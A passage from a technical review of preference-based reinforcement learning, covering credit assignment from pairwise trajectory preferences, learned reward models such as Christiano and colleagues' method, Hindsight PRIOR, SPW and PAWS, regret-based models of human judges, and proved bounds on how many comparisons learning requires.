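| Mean reward per step | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the mean | Loss with ordinary preferences | Loss with graded preferences |
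|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| −50 | 2 | 4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| −10 | 1 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| −50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| −10 | 2 | 20% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| −50 | 10 | 20% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| −10 | 3.33 | 33% | 16.4% | 11.7% |
| −50 | 16.66 | 33% | 17.1% | 11.5% |

The loss depends mainly on how large the variation is relative to the mean. A standard deviation of 5 around −50 gives the same 4.3 per cent loss as a standard deviation of 1 around −10. The low losses at the top of the table are fairly easy to achieve, because any shortest path is close to optimal when all steps have nearly the same reward.

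Graded preferences help more as the rewards become less even. In the last two rows they remove about a third of the loss, so the benchmark tasks probably understate the value of knowing how strong a preference is.

In many tasks, rewards vary much more than in any of these. The puddle walk, for example, has a mean reward of −1.5 per move and a standard deviation of 1.32, or 88 per cent of the mean. Wirth's largest standard deviation was a third of the mean, which kept almost all the rewards negative, as the numeric rule requires.

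### Results from other researchers

EPMC did less well in later tests by other researchers. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a new algorithm, DPS, which learns a reward for each state-action pair. The tests used EPMC's probabilistic rule and simulated judges who made mistakes. The tasks were mountain car, randomly generated decision processes, and RiverSwim, where a small reward is easy to find and a much larger one requires persistent exploration. DPS did significantly better in all three.

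Part of the gap arises because Novoseller and colleagues measured the reward collected during learning, and EPMC never stops taking random actions. They did tune EPMC carefully, running each of 81 combinations of α and η 100 times for each task and type of judge. The best η ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. In mountain car it was 0.8 for the judge who made the most random errors under the logistic formula and 0.4 for one who was almost always right. Someone using EPMC with a real person would not know in advance which value to choose.

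*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* scores the policy at the end, which avoids the problem of measuring rewards during learning. One of its tasks is a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent can move only right or down and three random squares carry a reward. EPMC hardly improved as the number of walks rose from 30 to 120. The paper suggests that EPMC explores almost at random. EPMC used η = 0.8, so when there are two actions, the agent never chooses either one more than 60 per cent of the time.

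If the test used the numeric rule, there is a simpler explanation. Every walk on that grid takes six moves, and the agent always reaches a given square after the same number of moves, so the factor z is 1 at every shared square. EPMC therefore records no difference between the actions, however many preferences it receives. The paper's other task would cause the same problem, because every trajectory has five steps and each step has its own four states.

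### Judges who make mistakes

Wirth's judge never erred, so a person would probably have to provide more preferences than were counted here. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes two kinds of error that researchers now often simulate. In the first, the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula and errs mostly when two trajectories are almost equally good. In the second, the judge reverses a fixed share of its answers, such as 10 or 15 per cent, including some where one trajectory is clearly better.

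Under the probabilistic rule, if the judge reverses a random share p of the answers, the useful excess over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so the agent needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many preferences. The earlier example with ten overlapping states, which needed 400 preferences, would need 625 with 10 per cent of answers reversed and about 816 with 15 per cent.

More preferences can make up for such errors. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reports an example from a simulated walking task, using a different learning method and feedback from two reliable and three noisy experts. Performance was well below the best level after 500 to 1,000 comparisons but high after 3,000 to 5,000. Extra comparisons did not bring the same improvement when most of the feedback came from adversarial experts.

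Errors that depend on what the trajectories look like may be harder to correct. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a method designed to filter out uniform errors could have more trouble detecting errors of this kind. A judge who overrates fast movement, for example, would push EPMC's estimates in the same direction every time, so averaging would not remove the error.

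## Can a learned per-step reward do the attribution?

EPMC assigns credit by formula, and each of its formulas suits only some tasks. Most later algorithms use a per-step reward model instead. They search for step scores that give the preferred trajectory in each pair the higher total, then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with these scores as rewards.

### Returns as sums of features

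Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state s by a list of numbers, its features φ(s), and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = w · φ(s). The return of a trajectory is then a weighted sum as well:

R(τ) = w · ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) = Σ γ^t · φ(s_t).

The agent can compute ψ(τ), the total of each feature along the trajectory, without knowing how the environment works. A preference for τ₁ over τ₂ becomes a condition on the weights:

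w · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) > 0.

On the grid, the simplest choice is one feature per square. Without discounting, ψ then counts how often a walk enters each square, and w is a table of 25 rewards. Suppose the judge prefers the detour to the puddle walk. The squares that both walks enter equally often cancel out, which leaves

r(A1) + r(A2) + r(D2) + r(D3) > r(C3) + r(C4).

From the same verdict, EPMC would learn only about A1 and C2, where the two walks made different moves. The reward table also gains information about D2 and C3, which only one of the walks visited.

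Many sets of weights satisfy such conditions, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. The fastest version maximises the total difference in return across all verdicts, doubling any difference that contradicts the judge and keeping every weight between −1 and 1. A standard solver did this in under 0.1 seconds. A more elaborate Bayesian version took 80 to 150 seconds and was not clearly better.

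With a reward for every state, the agent can use the Bellman equation, which PBPI could not do. It can rescore every recorded move and estimate Q-values from all of them. Old verdicts also stay useful, unlike PBPI's comparison at C1, because a verdict on two complete walks depends on the rewards of the squares they crossed, which do not change with the policy.

In the acrobot task, the agent produced ten trajectories per round and asked for one preference (two in the first round). After 15 rounds and 16 preferences, the median run reached the target in about 211 steps, compared with 385 for EPMC. There were only ten runs, and the experimenters made sure that each encountered a preference within the first three rounds, because a random policy rarely reaches the target. The new method also used a different type of policy and exploration, so the reward model may not explain the whole gap.

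An algorithm can score whole trajectories directly, for instance from their length, instead of splitting the return among steps. Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that this avoids credit assignment. Separate step scores, though, let the agent use any standard reward-based method to improve its policy.

### One verdict, many states

A reward table still has no information about squares that no judged walk has entered. Features can let the agent estimate scores for those squares too. Suppose the agent describes each move by two features, one that is always 1 and one that is 1 only if the move enters a wet square. A single verdict about C3 then changes the scores of all the wet squares. Once the agent has learned that wet squares are bad, it will give a low score to any square that looks wet, such as B4, even if it has never been there.

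In tasks with continuous states, the 2016 algorithm used bell-shaped features centred on states the agent had observed, so each preference also changed the scores of nearby states. PBPI's ranker could also generalise, but only from first actions, whereas a reward model can learn from every step of both trajectories.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the fixed features with a neural network that learns its own. People watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The network scored each step, and the researchers trained it to maximise the probability of the observed choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to each clip's summed scores. The formula included a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random. Meanwhile, the agent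 kept learning from the current scores and producing new clips.

| Behaviour | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, and equal to or better than the true reward on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Learned to flip repeatedly and land upright |
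| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of each episode |

These tasks were far harder than the three-action pendulum, on which PBPI used at least 300 comparisons per round. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the network supplied rewards for the rest.

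The short clips made credit assignment easier, but with single frames the agent would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. Christiano and colleagues found that the agent learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. They chose the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was going on. Even so, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to complete the first level of the game Q*bert, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

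### Two steps, one total

A verdict constrains only the sum of the scores, so the division among the steps remains open. The puddle walk includes a move into C3 and then a move into C4, which together cost six points. Here are three ways to divide those points:

| Reward for entering C3 | Reward for entering C4 | Return of the puddle walk | Return of a walk that turns off from C3 to D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
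| −5 (true) | −1 (true) | −12 | −12 |
| −3 | −3 | −12 | −10 |
| −1 | −5 | −12 | −8 |

Comparisons among the three original walks don't distinguish these rows. Learning the wrong row matters once the agent makes one of the two moves without the other. If it has learned the last row, it will consider the walk through C3 and D3 as good as the direct walk, because both return −8, and it may go straight into the puddle.

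Training a neural network settles on one of the possible divisions of the reward among the steps, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the judge. The nearly flat rewards that *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* found in the box-closing task are one example. In another of the paper's tasks, a robot arm unplugs a peg. More than 40 per cent of the steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the standard model gave most steps a reward between about 0.4 and 0.5.

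### Which comparisons settle it?

Comparing the puddle walk with the walk through D3 would distinguish the three rows. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would prefer the walk through D3 with probability 0.5 if the first row is correct, 0.88 if the second is, and 0.98 if the third is.

Adding a vector v to the weights doesn't change the predicted preference between trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ if v · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) = 0. To rule out every nonzero v of this kind, the comparisons must include as many linearly independent feature differences as there are features, so a reward with fewer features needs fewer independent comparisons.

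With the two features for moves and wet squares, two kinds of comparison are enough to recover the rewards. Let m be the reward for each move and p the extra reward for entering a wet square. The detour takes ten moves and the puddle walk eight, one of them into a wet square. If the judge prefers the detour to the puddle walk, then 2m − p > 0. This preference alone could mean that the judge likes long walks. But if the judge also prefers the direct walk to the detour, then −2m > 0, so each move must have a negative reward. A Bradley–Terry judge would choose the preferred walk 88 per cent of the time in both comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of two points in total reward. Solving 2m − p = 2 and −2m = 2 gives m = −1 and p = −4, which are the true values.

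The agent would learn less from a judge who never errs. It would learn that a wet square is worse than two extra moves, but not whether avoiding one is worth twenty extra moves. If the number of moves were the agent's only feature, it could not explain both verdicts, because one requires m to be positive and the other negative.

Learning the full table of 25 squares requires more varied comparisons. Comparing two walks that are identical except that one steps to a neighbouring square and back reveals the sum of the two squares' rewards. Enough such comparisons determine the table almost completely. The agent could still add a point to every second square, as on a chessboard, and subtract a point from the others without changing any comparison. It could also change the reward for entering E5, which every walk does exactly once. Neither change affects which walk is best, as long as every walk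 has to finish at E5. The comparisons therefore depend on 23 independent combinations of the 25 unknown rewards, and the agent needs at least 23 different comparisons to determine them.

Equal-length clips leave a more dangerous ambiguity. Adding the same amount to every step's reward changes both clips' totals equally, so no comparison can detect it. On the grid, adding two points per step would turn the penalty for an ordinary move into a reward, and the agent would do best by never reaching E5. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero and removed variable-length episodes from their tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead added synthetic preferences that reduced this ambiguity, and the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

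The compared clips also have to cover new situations as the agent reaches them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned in the game Pong to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The early clips had not covered the situations the agent later reached.

### Importance from a world model

If the verdicts do not determine how to divide the return, the agent can use another source of information. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the preceding states and actions. The network's attention mechanism gives each earlier step a weight in the prediction. The method assumes that steps with large weights also mattered to the judge.

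During training, the reward model predicts a clip's return. The method then divides that return among the steps in proportion to their weights and adds a penalty for every step whose score differs from its share. If the predicted return is 8 and the clip's four steps have weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, their shares are 0.8, 4.8, 1.6 and 0.8. All the shares have the same sign, so if the second step was a blunder in an otherwise good clip, the method would push its score up.

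The experiments covered six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and three locomotion tasks, with a program supplying the preferences. On a scale where 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on the arm tasks. PEBBLE, the algorithm it extends, scored 0.56, and none of the three other extensions of PEBBLE scored higher than that. On locomotion, Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.59, PEBBLE 0.48 and the best of the others 0.55. In a door-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR reached a success rate of 100 per cent after about 350,000 steps rather than 550,000. Because preferences arrived at a fixed rate, it also needed fewer of them.

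Two further tests help to explain the gain. Dividing the return equally among the steps brought little or no improvement over PEBBLE, so the weights themselves were useful. When the penalty was strong enough to outweigh the preferences, the agent learned nothing. The world model can suggest which steps matter, but the information about what is good has to come from the judge's preferences.

The method was also fairly robust to wrong verdicts. In a window-opening task, it did better with 20 per cent of the verdicts reversed than PEBBLE did with none reversed. But the verdicts came from a simulated judge, which adds up rewards and has no attention to compare, so these experiments cannot test whether a world model's attention matches a person's.

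### Weights from a demonstration

Search-based preference weighting (SPW), the method in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, takes its weights from an expert's demonstration. For each step of a judged segment, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The weight of step t is

w_t = exp(−d_t/κ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/κ),

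where κ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. The reward model then has to explain the verdicts with the weighted sum Σ w_t · r(s_t, a_t) instead of the plain sum. A very large κ makes all the weights equal and brings back the standard model. In the experiments, 0.7 worked best.

The researchers gave SPW a single demonstration and 100 or 200 preferences in each of eight Meta-World tasks. All the methods learned from the same fixed recordings. Averaging the reported success rates over the eight tasks gives:

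| Method | 100 preferences | 200 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 45% | 42% |
| LiRE, which ranks lists of segments | 54% | 56% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

Doubling the number of preferences did not help the standard model, as one would expect if the extra preferences left the same ambiguity in place, though results varied a lot between runs. SPW's largest improvement over the standard model was in the box-closing task, where it succeeded 47 per cent of the time with 100 preferences, compared with 2 per cent. With 200 preferences from people instead of a program, SPW succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts at box-closing and 70 per cent at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19 and 39 per cent for a transformer-based reward model.

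SPW had a demonstration that the methods in the table lacked. The demonstration alone does not explain SPW's lead, because imitating it succeeded in only 18 per cent of box-closing attempts, and other ways of combining one demonstration with preferences usually did worse than SPW. How the weights were used in training also mattered. With 200 preferences in a sweeping task, SPW reached 75 per cent, but using the same weights to set targets, as Hindsight PRIOR does, reached only 37 per cent. The paper suggests that the extra penalty this adds conflicts with the preferences.

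SPW works best if the important steps are the ones that resemble the demonstration, but a mistake may not resemble it. If the expert walks around the puddle, stepping into it is unlike anything in the demonstration, so that step gets a small weight and does little to explain why the judge rejected the walk.

### Keeping the segment whole

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that the trouble comes from training the reward model to rank whole segments and then using it to score single steps, for which it had no training signal. Their method uses only the sum of the step scores over a segment, A(τ). It trains the policy to imitate every action in the segment with the same weight, exp(A(τ)/λ). A small λ concentrates the training on a few top-scoring segments, while a large λ weights all segments nearly equally.

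The three walks on the grid show how this can work without step-by-step credit. Relative to the best possible return of −8, the direct walk scores 0, the detour −2 and the puddle walk −4. With λ = 2, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. The direct walk and the detour both go right at C2, and together they have 91 per cent of the total weight, so the new policy goes right there 91 per cent of the time. The puddle walk's sensible moves lose weight along with its bad one, but this does little harm because the direct walk makes the same sensible moves at the squares they share.

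The tests used ten Meta-World tasks and four locomotion tasks, with 50 or 500 preferences from a program. These are the average success rates on Meta-World:

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded behaviour | 46% | 57% |
| Transformer-based reward model | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS model, single-step weights | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS model, whole-segment weights | 51% | 78% |

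The last two rows isolate the effect best because they differ only in how the agent uses the learned scores. In another test, the model was trained once on segments of 64 steps, and the segments were then shortened for the policy updates. The success rate fell from 78 per cent with 64 steps to 70 per cent with 16 and 64 per cent with eight. PAWS had a smaller advantage over the best competing method, and it was hardly noticeable with 50 preferences. In a small test where ten human judges each made 50 comparisons per task, PAWS had the best average in both tasks.

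The recordings suited the method, however, because they came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions are mixed at random within a segment. PAWS avoids relying on a doubtful attribution, but it does not identify which step caused the preference. If all the recorded walks that contained a good move also contained the same bad one, PAWS would imitate both.

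### Do people add up rewards?

All these methods except PAWS assume that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the regret of a segment, which is different from the regret that an agent accumulates while learning:

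regret(σ) = Σ (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)) = −Σ A*(s_t, a_t).

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage, A* = Q* − V*, is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The probability that a person prefers one segment to another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with each segment's negated regret in place of its return.

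Two segments on the grid start at C1. One goes to C2 and D2, the other back to B1 and A1. Each loses two points, so a judge who adds up rewards has no preference. But the first makes progress towards E5, while the second wastes two moves and needs two more to return. The second segment's regret is 4, so a judge who follows regret prefers the first 98 per cent of the time. Most people would presumably prefer the first too.

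For complete walks from A1 to E5, the two theories make the same predictions, because the regrets of the direct walk, the detour and the puddle walk (0, 2 and 4) differ by the same amounts as their returns. Their predictions differ for short clips that begin or end in different places, which are what Christiano and colleagues showed people. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Policies learned under the regret model also tended to be better.

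Regret changes which moves get the credit. Under the true rewards, every move on the grid loses points, and the agent still has to work out which losses it could have avoided. Regret assigns all four points of the puddle walk to the move up from C2, both points of the detour to the move back down from A2, and none to the move up from A1. An agent that has learned these values can take the action with the highest value in each state, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Contrastive Preference Learning (2024) also starts from regret, but trains the policy directly without a reward model. In the *PAWS* experiments, it averaged 43 per cent with 50 preferences and 68 per cent with 500.

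But this makes judging harder. As with action preferences, a person must recognise which actions are good in the long run to prefer the segment with less regret. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it is less realistic to assume people can do this when they know little about the task.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people do judge by regret, the standard method learns advantages and then uses them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake is harmless if the best action in every state has a score of exactly zero. The highest total score available from any state is then zero, so the agent chooses the same actions whether it maximizes the total or only the score of its next action.

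Learned scores are never that exact. Suppose moving right from A1 and moving left from B1 both score 0.1. An agent that treats the scores as rewards gains 0.2 each time it walks from A1 to B1 and back, so it may never leave. The agent can get stuck this way only if it can find a loop whose scores add up to more than zero.

The 2023 paper suggests this is one reason why reward models work so well in practice even though people do not seem to add up rewards. The explanation fits a 2017 result from the driving game Enduro, where people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better with their preferences than with the game's own points. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* likewise found that the summed-reward model could recover good rewards from people who had been trained to judge by regret. But regret cannot explain another result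 from the 2017 experiments. When the learned reward was trained on 1,400 judgements from a program that added up the true rewards, it worked slightly better than the true reward on the robot tasks.

Modeling preferences by regret does not remove the ambiguity within a segment, because regret is also a sum over steps. The 2022 paper proves that regret-based preferences identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, but only with infinitely many preferences that cover every possible pair of segments. PAWS learns an advantage function from a few hundred preferences, and its single-step scores were unreliable.

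Advantages are also harder to reuse than rewards. If somebody drains the puddle, the agent can change the reward for entering C3 and plan again, but it has to revise the advantage of every move that could lead there. If somebody builds a wall instead, the rewards for the remaining moves stay the same, but advantages may change across the whole grid. Wirth and colleagues point out in their survey that a reward is easier to transfer to another task because it does not depend on how the environment responds to actions.

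## What has been proved about the speed of learning from preferences?

A proof about learning speed covers every task and judge that meet its assumptions, including the hardest ones. Experiments test only a few tasks and kinds of judge, so they usually show far faster learning than proofs guarantee. Most proofs about learning from preferences build on dueling bandits, which have only one state and therefore no credit to assign.

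### Duels between arms

In a dueling bandit problem, arm i beats arm j with a fixed probability q that the agent doesn't know. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the margin q − 1/2 to describe how hard two arms are to separate. An agent needs about 1/margin² duels to see which arm is better, which is about 100 duels if the better arm wins 60 per cent of the time and about 10,000 if it wins 51 per cent.

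The regret of a round is the average of the best arm's margins over the two arms the agent picked. If the best arm would beat them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, the regret is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. The agent can be sure of avoiding regret only by comparing the best arm with itself, from which it learns nothing. In reinforcement learning, policies replace arms, and the regret is usually the average amount by which the two policies' expected returns fall short of the best possible.

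### Three kinds of guarantee

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls towards zero. An asymptotic guarantee shows that this happens eventually, and may show how fast total regret grows in the long run, but it doesn't specify how many rounds must pass before that rate applies.

A finite-time regret bound holds after any number of rounds T. If the total regret is at most 100√T, the average per round is at most 1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.1 after a million.

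Sample complexity is the number of comparisons or trajectories the agent needs to return a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. It counts every comparison equally, however bad the trajectories were. That suits a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but regret is a better measure when each trajectory is a patient's treatment.

A sample-complexity bound gives a regret bound if the agent knows the number of rounds, T, in advance. The agent searches for the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T, then plays the arm it found for the remaining rounds. A wrong choice adds at most T to the regret, so errors add at most T · (1/T) = 1 to the expected regret.

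### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues gave the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), keeps two sets of beliefs: how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and what reward each state-action pair carries. In each round, the agent takes these steps:

1. Draw one possible environment and one possible set of rewards at random from its current beliefs, and compute the best policy for that combination.
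2. Draw another environment and set of rewards independently, and compute the best policy for those.
3. Run both policies and ask the judge which trajectory is better.
4. Update the beliefs about the environment by counting where each action led.
5. Update the beliefs about the rewards by Bayesian linear regression.

When the agent is uncertain, the draws vary widely and so do its policies. As it learns, the draws and policies become more alike, so it explores less without needing an exploration rate like EXP3's.

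The regression in step 5 assigns the credit. For each comparison, let x be the list of differences in how often the two trajectories used each state-action pair, and let y be 1/2 if the judge preferred the first trajectory and −1/2 otherwise. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = M⁻¹ · Σ y·x, where M = λI + Σ x·xᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ ≥ 1 keeps the estimates near zero until there is evidence. The agent draws its rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance proportional to M⁻¹.

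Suppose λ is 1 and the judge prefers the detour to the puddle walk. The moves that both walks made equally often cancel out, which leaves five moves with a difference of +1 and three with −1. Then the judge also prefers the direct walk to the detour. The estimates change as follows:

| Moves | After the detour beats the puddle walk | After the direct walk also beats the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Up from A1, down from A2 | +0.056 | −0.130 |
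| Right from C2, up from D2, up from D3 | +0.056 | +0.109 |
| Up from C2, up from C3, right from C4 | −0.056 | −0.109 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

The first comparison gives equal credit to every move that differed. The second nearly doubles the estimates at C2, even though its two walks behaved identically there, because once the agent knows that the trip to A2 was a waste, something else must have caused the detour's win. EPMC can't make this inference because it computes credit for each comparison separately.

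### What the guarantee requires

Novoseller and colleagues proved that the policies DPS draws converge to the best one with high probability. They also proved that DPS's expected regret has an asymptotic rate of S · √(2AT · log A), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps taken. The expectation is an average over the environments possible under the agent's prior.

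The proof compares the regret in each round with the information gained about which policy is best. For one of the two policies, the squared regret is eventually at most SA/2 times that information. With trajectories of h steps there are at most A^(Sh) deterministic policies, so the agent can never gain more than S · h · log A in total. Over N rounds, the regret is then at most

√(SA/2 · S · h · log A · N) = S · √(AT · log A / 2), with T = hN.

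Doubling this to cover both policies gives the full result.

The proof assumes that the judge compares two trajectories by their total rewards, R₁ and R₂, and that the probability of preferring the first rises linearly with the difference, as 1/2 + c · (R₁ − R₂). A probability can't exceed 1, so if total rewards can differ by 100 points, c is at most 1/200. If the direct walk scores four points more than the puddle walk, the judge would then prefer it at most 52 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent under the Bradley–Terry formula.

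The bound is asymptotic because it applies only once the agent's beliefs about the environment have converged. If the agent knew the transition probabilities from the start, the bound would hold at any time. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* objects that this convergence could take a number of steps exponential in the length of the task.

DPS also has a drawback if the aim is to find the best policy quickly. Once the agent is fairly confident, both draws often produce the same policy, which keeps regret low but gives the agent no new information. Top-two Thompson sampling, from bandit research, instead compares the apparent best option with a plausible alternative. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, adapts this idea to trajectories in an algorithm called PSPL. The agent starts with a set of recorded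 preferences, possibly from a poor judge, and then explores without regard to its performance along the way. The paper proves the first Bayesian bounds for this setting on simple regret, the expected shortfall of the policy the agent finally recommends.

### Why a perfect judge can mislead

Like PBPI's sign test, counting wins can favour the worse policy even if the judge never makes a mistake. In an example from *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, one policy earns a return of 1 in a tenth of its trajectories and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.01. The second wins nine out of ten comparisons, although its average return is a tenth of the first's.

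A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would choose the better policy 52 per cent of the time. This judge chooses almost at random between returns of 0 and 0.01 but clearly prefers 1 to 0.01, so the choices carry some information about the size of the returns. If all the returns were a hundred times larger, though, the judge would choose the better policy only 34 per cent of the time.

To rule this out, the paper assumes that the better policy's trajectories win more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to its lead in expected return. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that some such assumption is necessary. If the judge never errs, or if the agent doesn't know how a lead in return translates into a probability of winning, two different policies can both be consistent with every possible verdict.

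Novoseller and colleagues saw a related effect in RiverSwim, where most versions of DPS did better with a somewhat noisy judge than with an almost perfect one. They attribute this to the difficulty of moving on from the small, easily found reward.

### A duel in every state

The 2020 algorithm that works backwards from the last step of the task runs a separate dueling bandit in every state, with the actions as arms. Its bound follows from three steps:

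1. To lose at most ε over H steps, the agent can afford an error of about ε/H in each state.
2. A good dueling-bandit algorithm can choose among A actions with that accuracy after about A/(ε/H)² = H²A/ε² comparisons.
3. There are S states, so the total is about H²SA/ε², multiplied by log(S/δ).

The second step also requires preferences to be consistent, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by at least the larger of the two margins.

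The values below are the bound and the best known lower limit for three actions, returns between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. Both omit constants and logarithms, so only their order of magnitude matters.

| Steps, H | States, S | Enough for this algorithm, H²SA/ε² | Needed by any algorithm, SA/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 12 million | 30,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 6 million | 60,000 |
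| 20 | 200 | 24 million | 60,000 |

The analysis counts the same square at two different steps as two states, so doubling a task's length usually doubles both S and H and raises the bound eightfold. Nobody could supply three million comparisons by hand, and even 30,000 would take 250 hours at half a minute each. But the lower limit applies to the hardest tasks with 100 states, which is why EPMC could learn mountain car with a few hundred comparisons.

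These figures hold with or without a simulator that can start in any state. Without one, the agent first has to reach the state it wants to study. The PEPS algorithm handles this by setting a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, then running an ordinary reinforcement learning method on that reward. When the agent arrives, it tries one action and then follows the policy already chosen for later steps. The next time it arrives, it tries a rival action, and the judge compares the two results.

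With a simulator, the agent needs about H³SA/ε² steps, or 30 million for the first row of the table. Without one, PEPS needs about H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε steps, or roughly three trillion for the same row.

In both versions, the judge compares only what happened from the chosen state onward. The action being tested is always known, much as in PBPI, so these bounds don't account for the difficulty of assigning credit within a trajectory.

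### Scoring the trajectory as a whole

A judge's opinion of a trajectory may not be a sum of scores for its individual steps. For example, a judge might mind the agent getting wet but not care about a second puddle, so the agent should avoid puddles only while it is dry.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, allow for such judges. They describe each trajectory by d features, such as "got wet at least once", and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. The agent estimates the weights from the verdicts by logistic regression. It keeps every policy that might still be the best, given the uncertainty in the weights. It then picks the two of these policies whose expected features differ most in ways it is still unsure about.

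With d features and known transition probabilities, the agent's regret over T rounds grows as d√T, regardless of the number of states, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the judge. This rate is close to optimal, because no algorithm can do better than d√T even in a bandit problem with the same number of features and numerical rewards. If the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities, the regret bound gains terms that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps, but it still grows as √T.

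### Turning preferences into rewards

Researchers have proved many results about learning from numerical rewards, and Wang and colleagues found a way to reuse them. They place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the verdicts so far. When the algorithm requests a reward, the interface does one of two things:

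- If all the remaining reward functions nearly agree about the item in question, it returns that value without consulting the judge.
- If they disagree, it has the judge compare the item with a fixed reference many times, works out the difference in reward from the share of wins, and drops the reward functions that no longer fit.

This only works if the judge's answers are independent. One person would probably give the same answer every time, so in practice the interface would need many people.

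If the judge compares single state-action pairs by their immediate reward and the agent stores its estimates in a table, the agent needs about H³SA/ε² trajectories, the same as the underlying reward-based algorithm. It also needs about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. This number doesn't depend on how many trajectories the algorithm uses, because the interface stops querying the judge once it has learned the rewards.

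The symbol α stands for the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the curve flattens as the difference grows:

| Largest possible difference | How often the judge picks the worse option | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 490 million |
| 20 | 1 in 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

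If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the rewards of two single steps differ by at most 1, and the factor is a manageable 26. The total rewards of two trajectories of H steps can differ by as much as H, so the bound for trajectory preferences grows exponentially with H. A trajectory that leads by nine points wins 99.988 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by ten wins 99.995 per cent. Each comparison records only which trajectory won, so telling a nine-point lead from a ten-point lead takes a very large number of comparisons.

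The interface worsens the problem by comparing every trajectory with a single reference from a random policy. As the agent improves, its trajectories beat the reference almost every time, so the comparisons become uninformative. Comparing two good trajectories would keep the differences small. The exponential factor appears in an upper bound, which doesn't prove that every algorithm must incur it. The factor doesn't arise in the 2020 analysis, where the total return lies between 0 and 1.

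### Judges with no fixed scale

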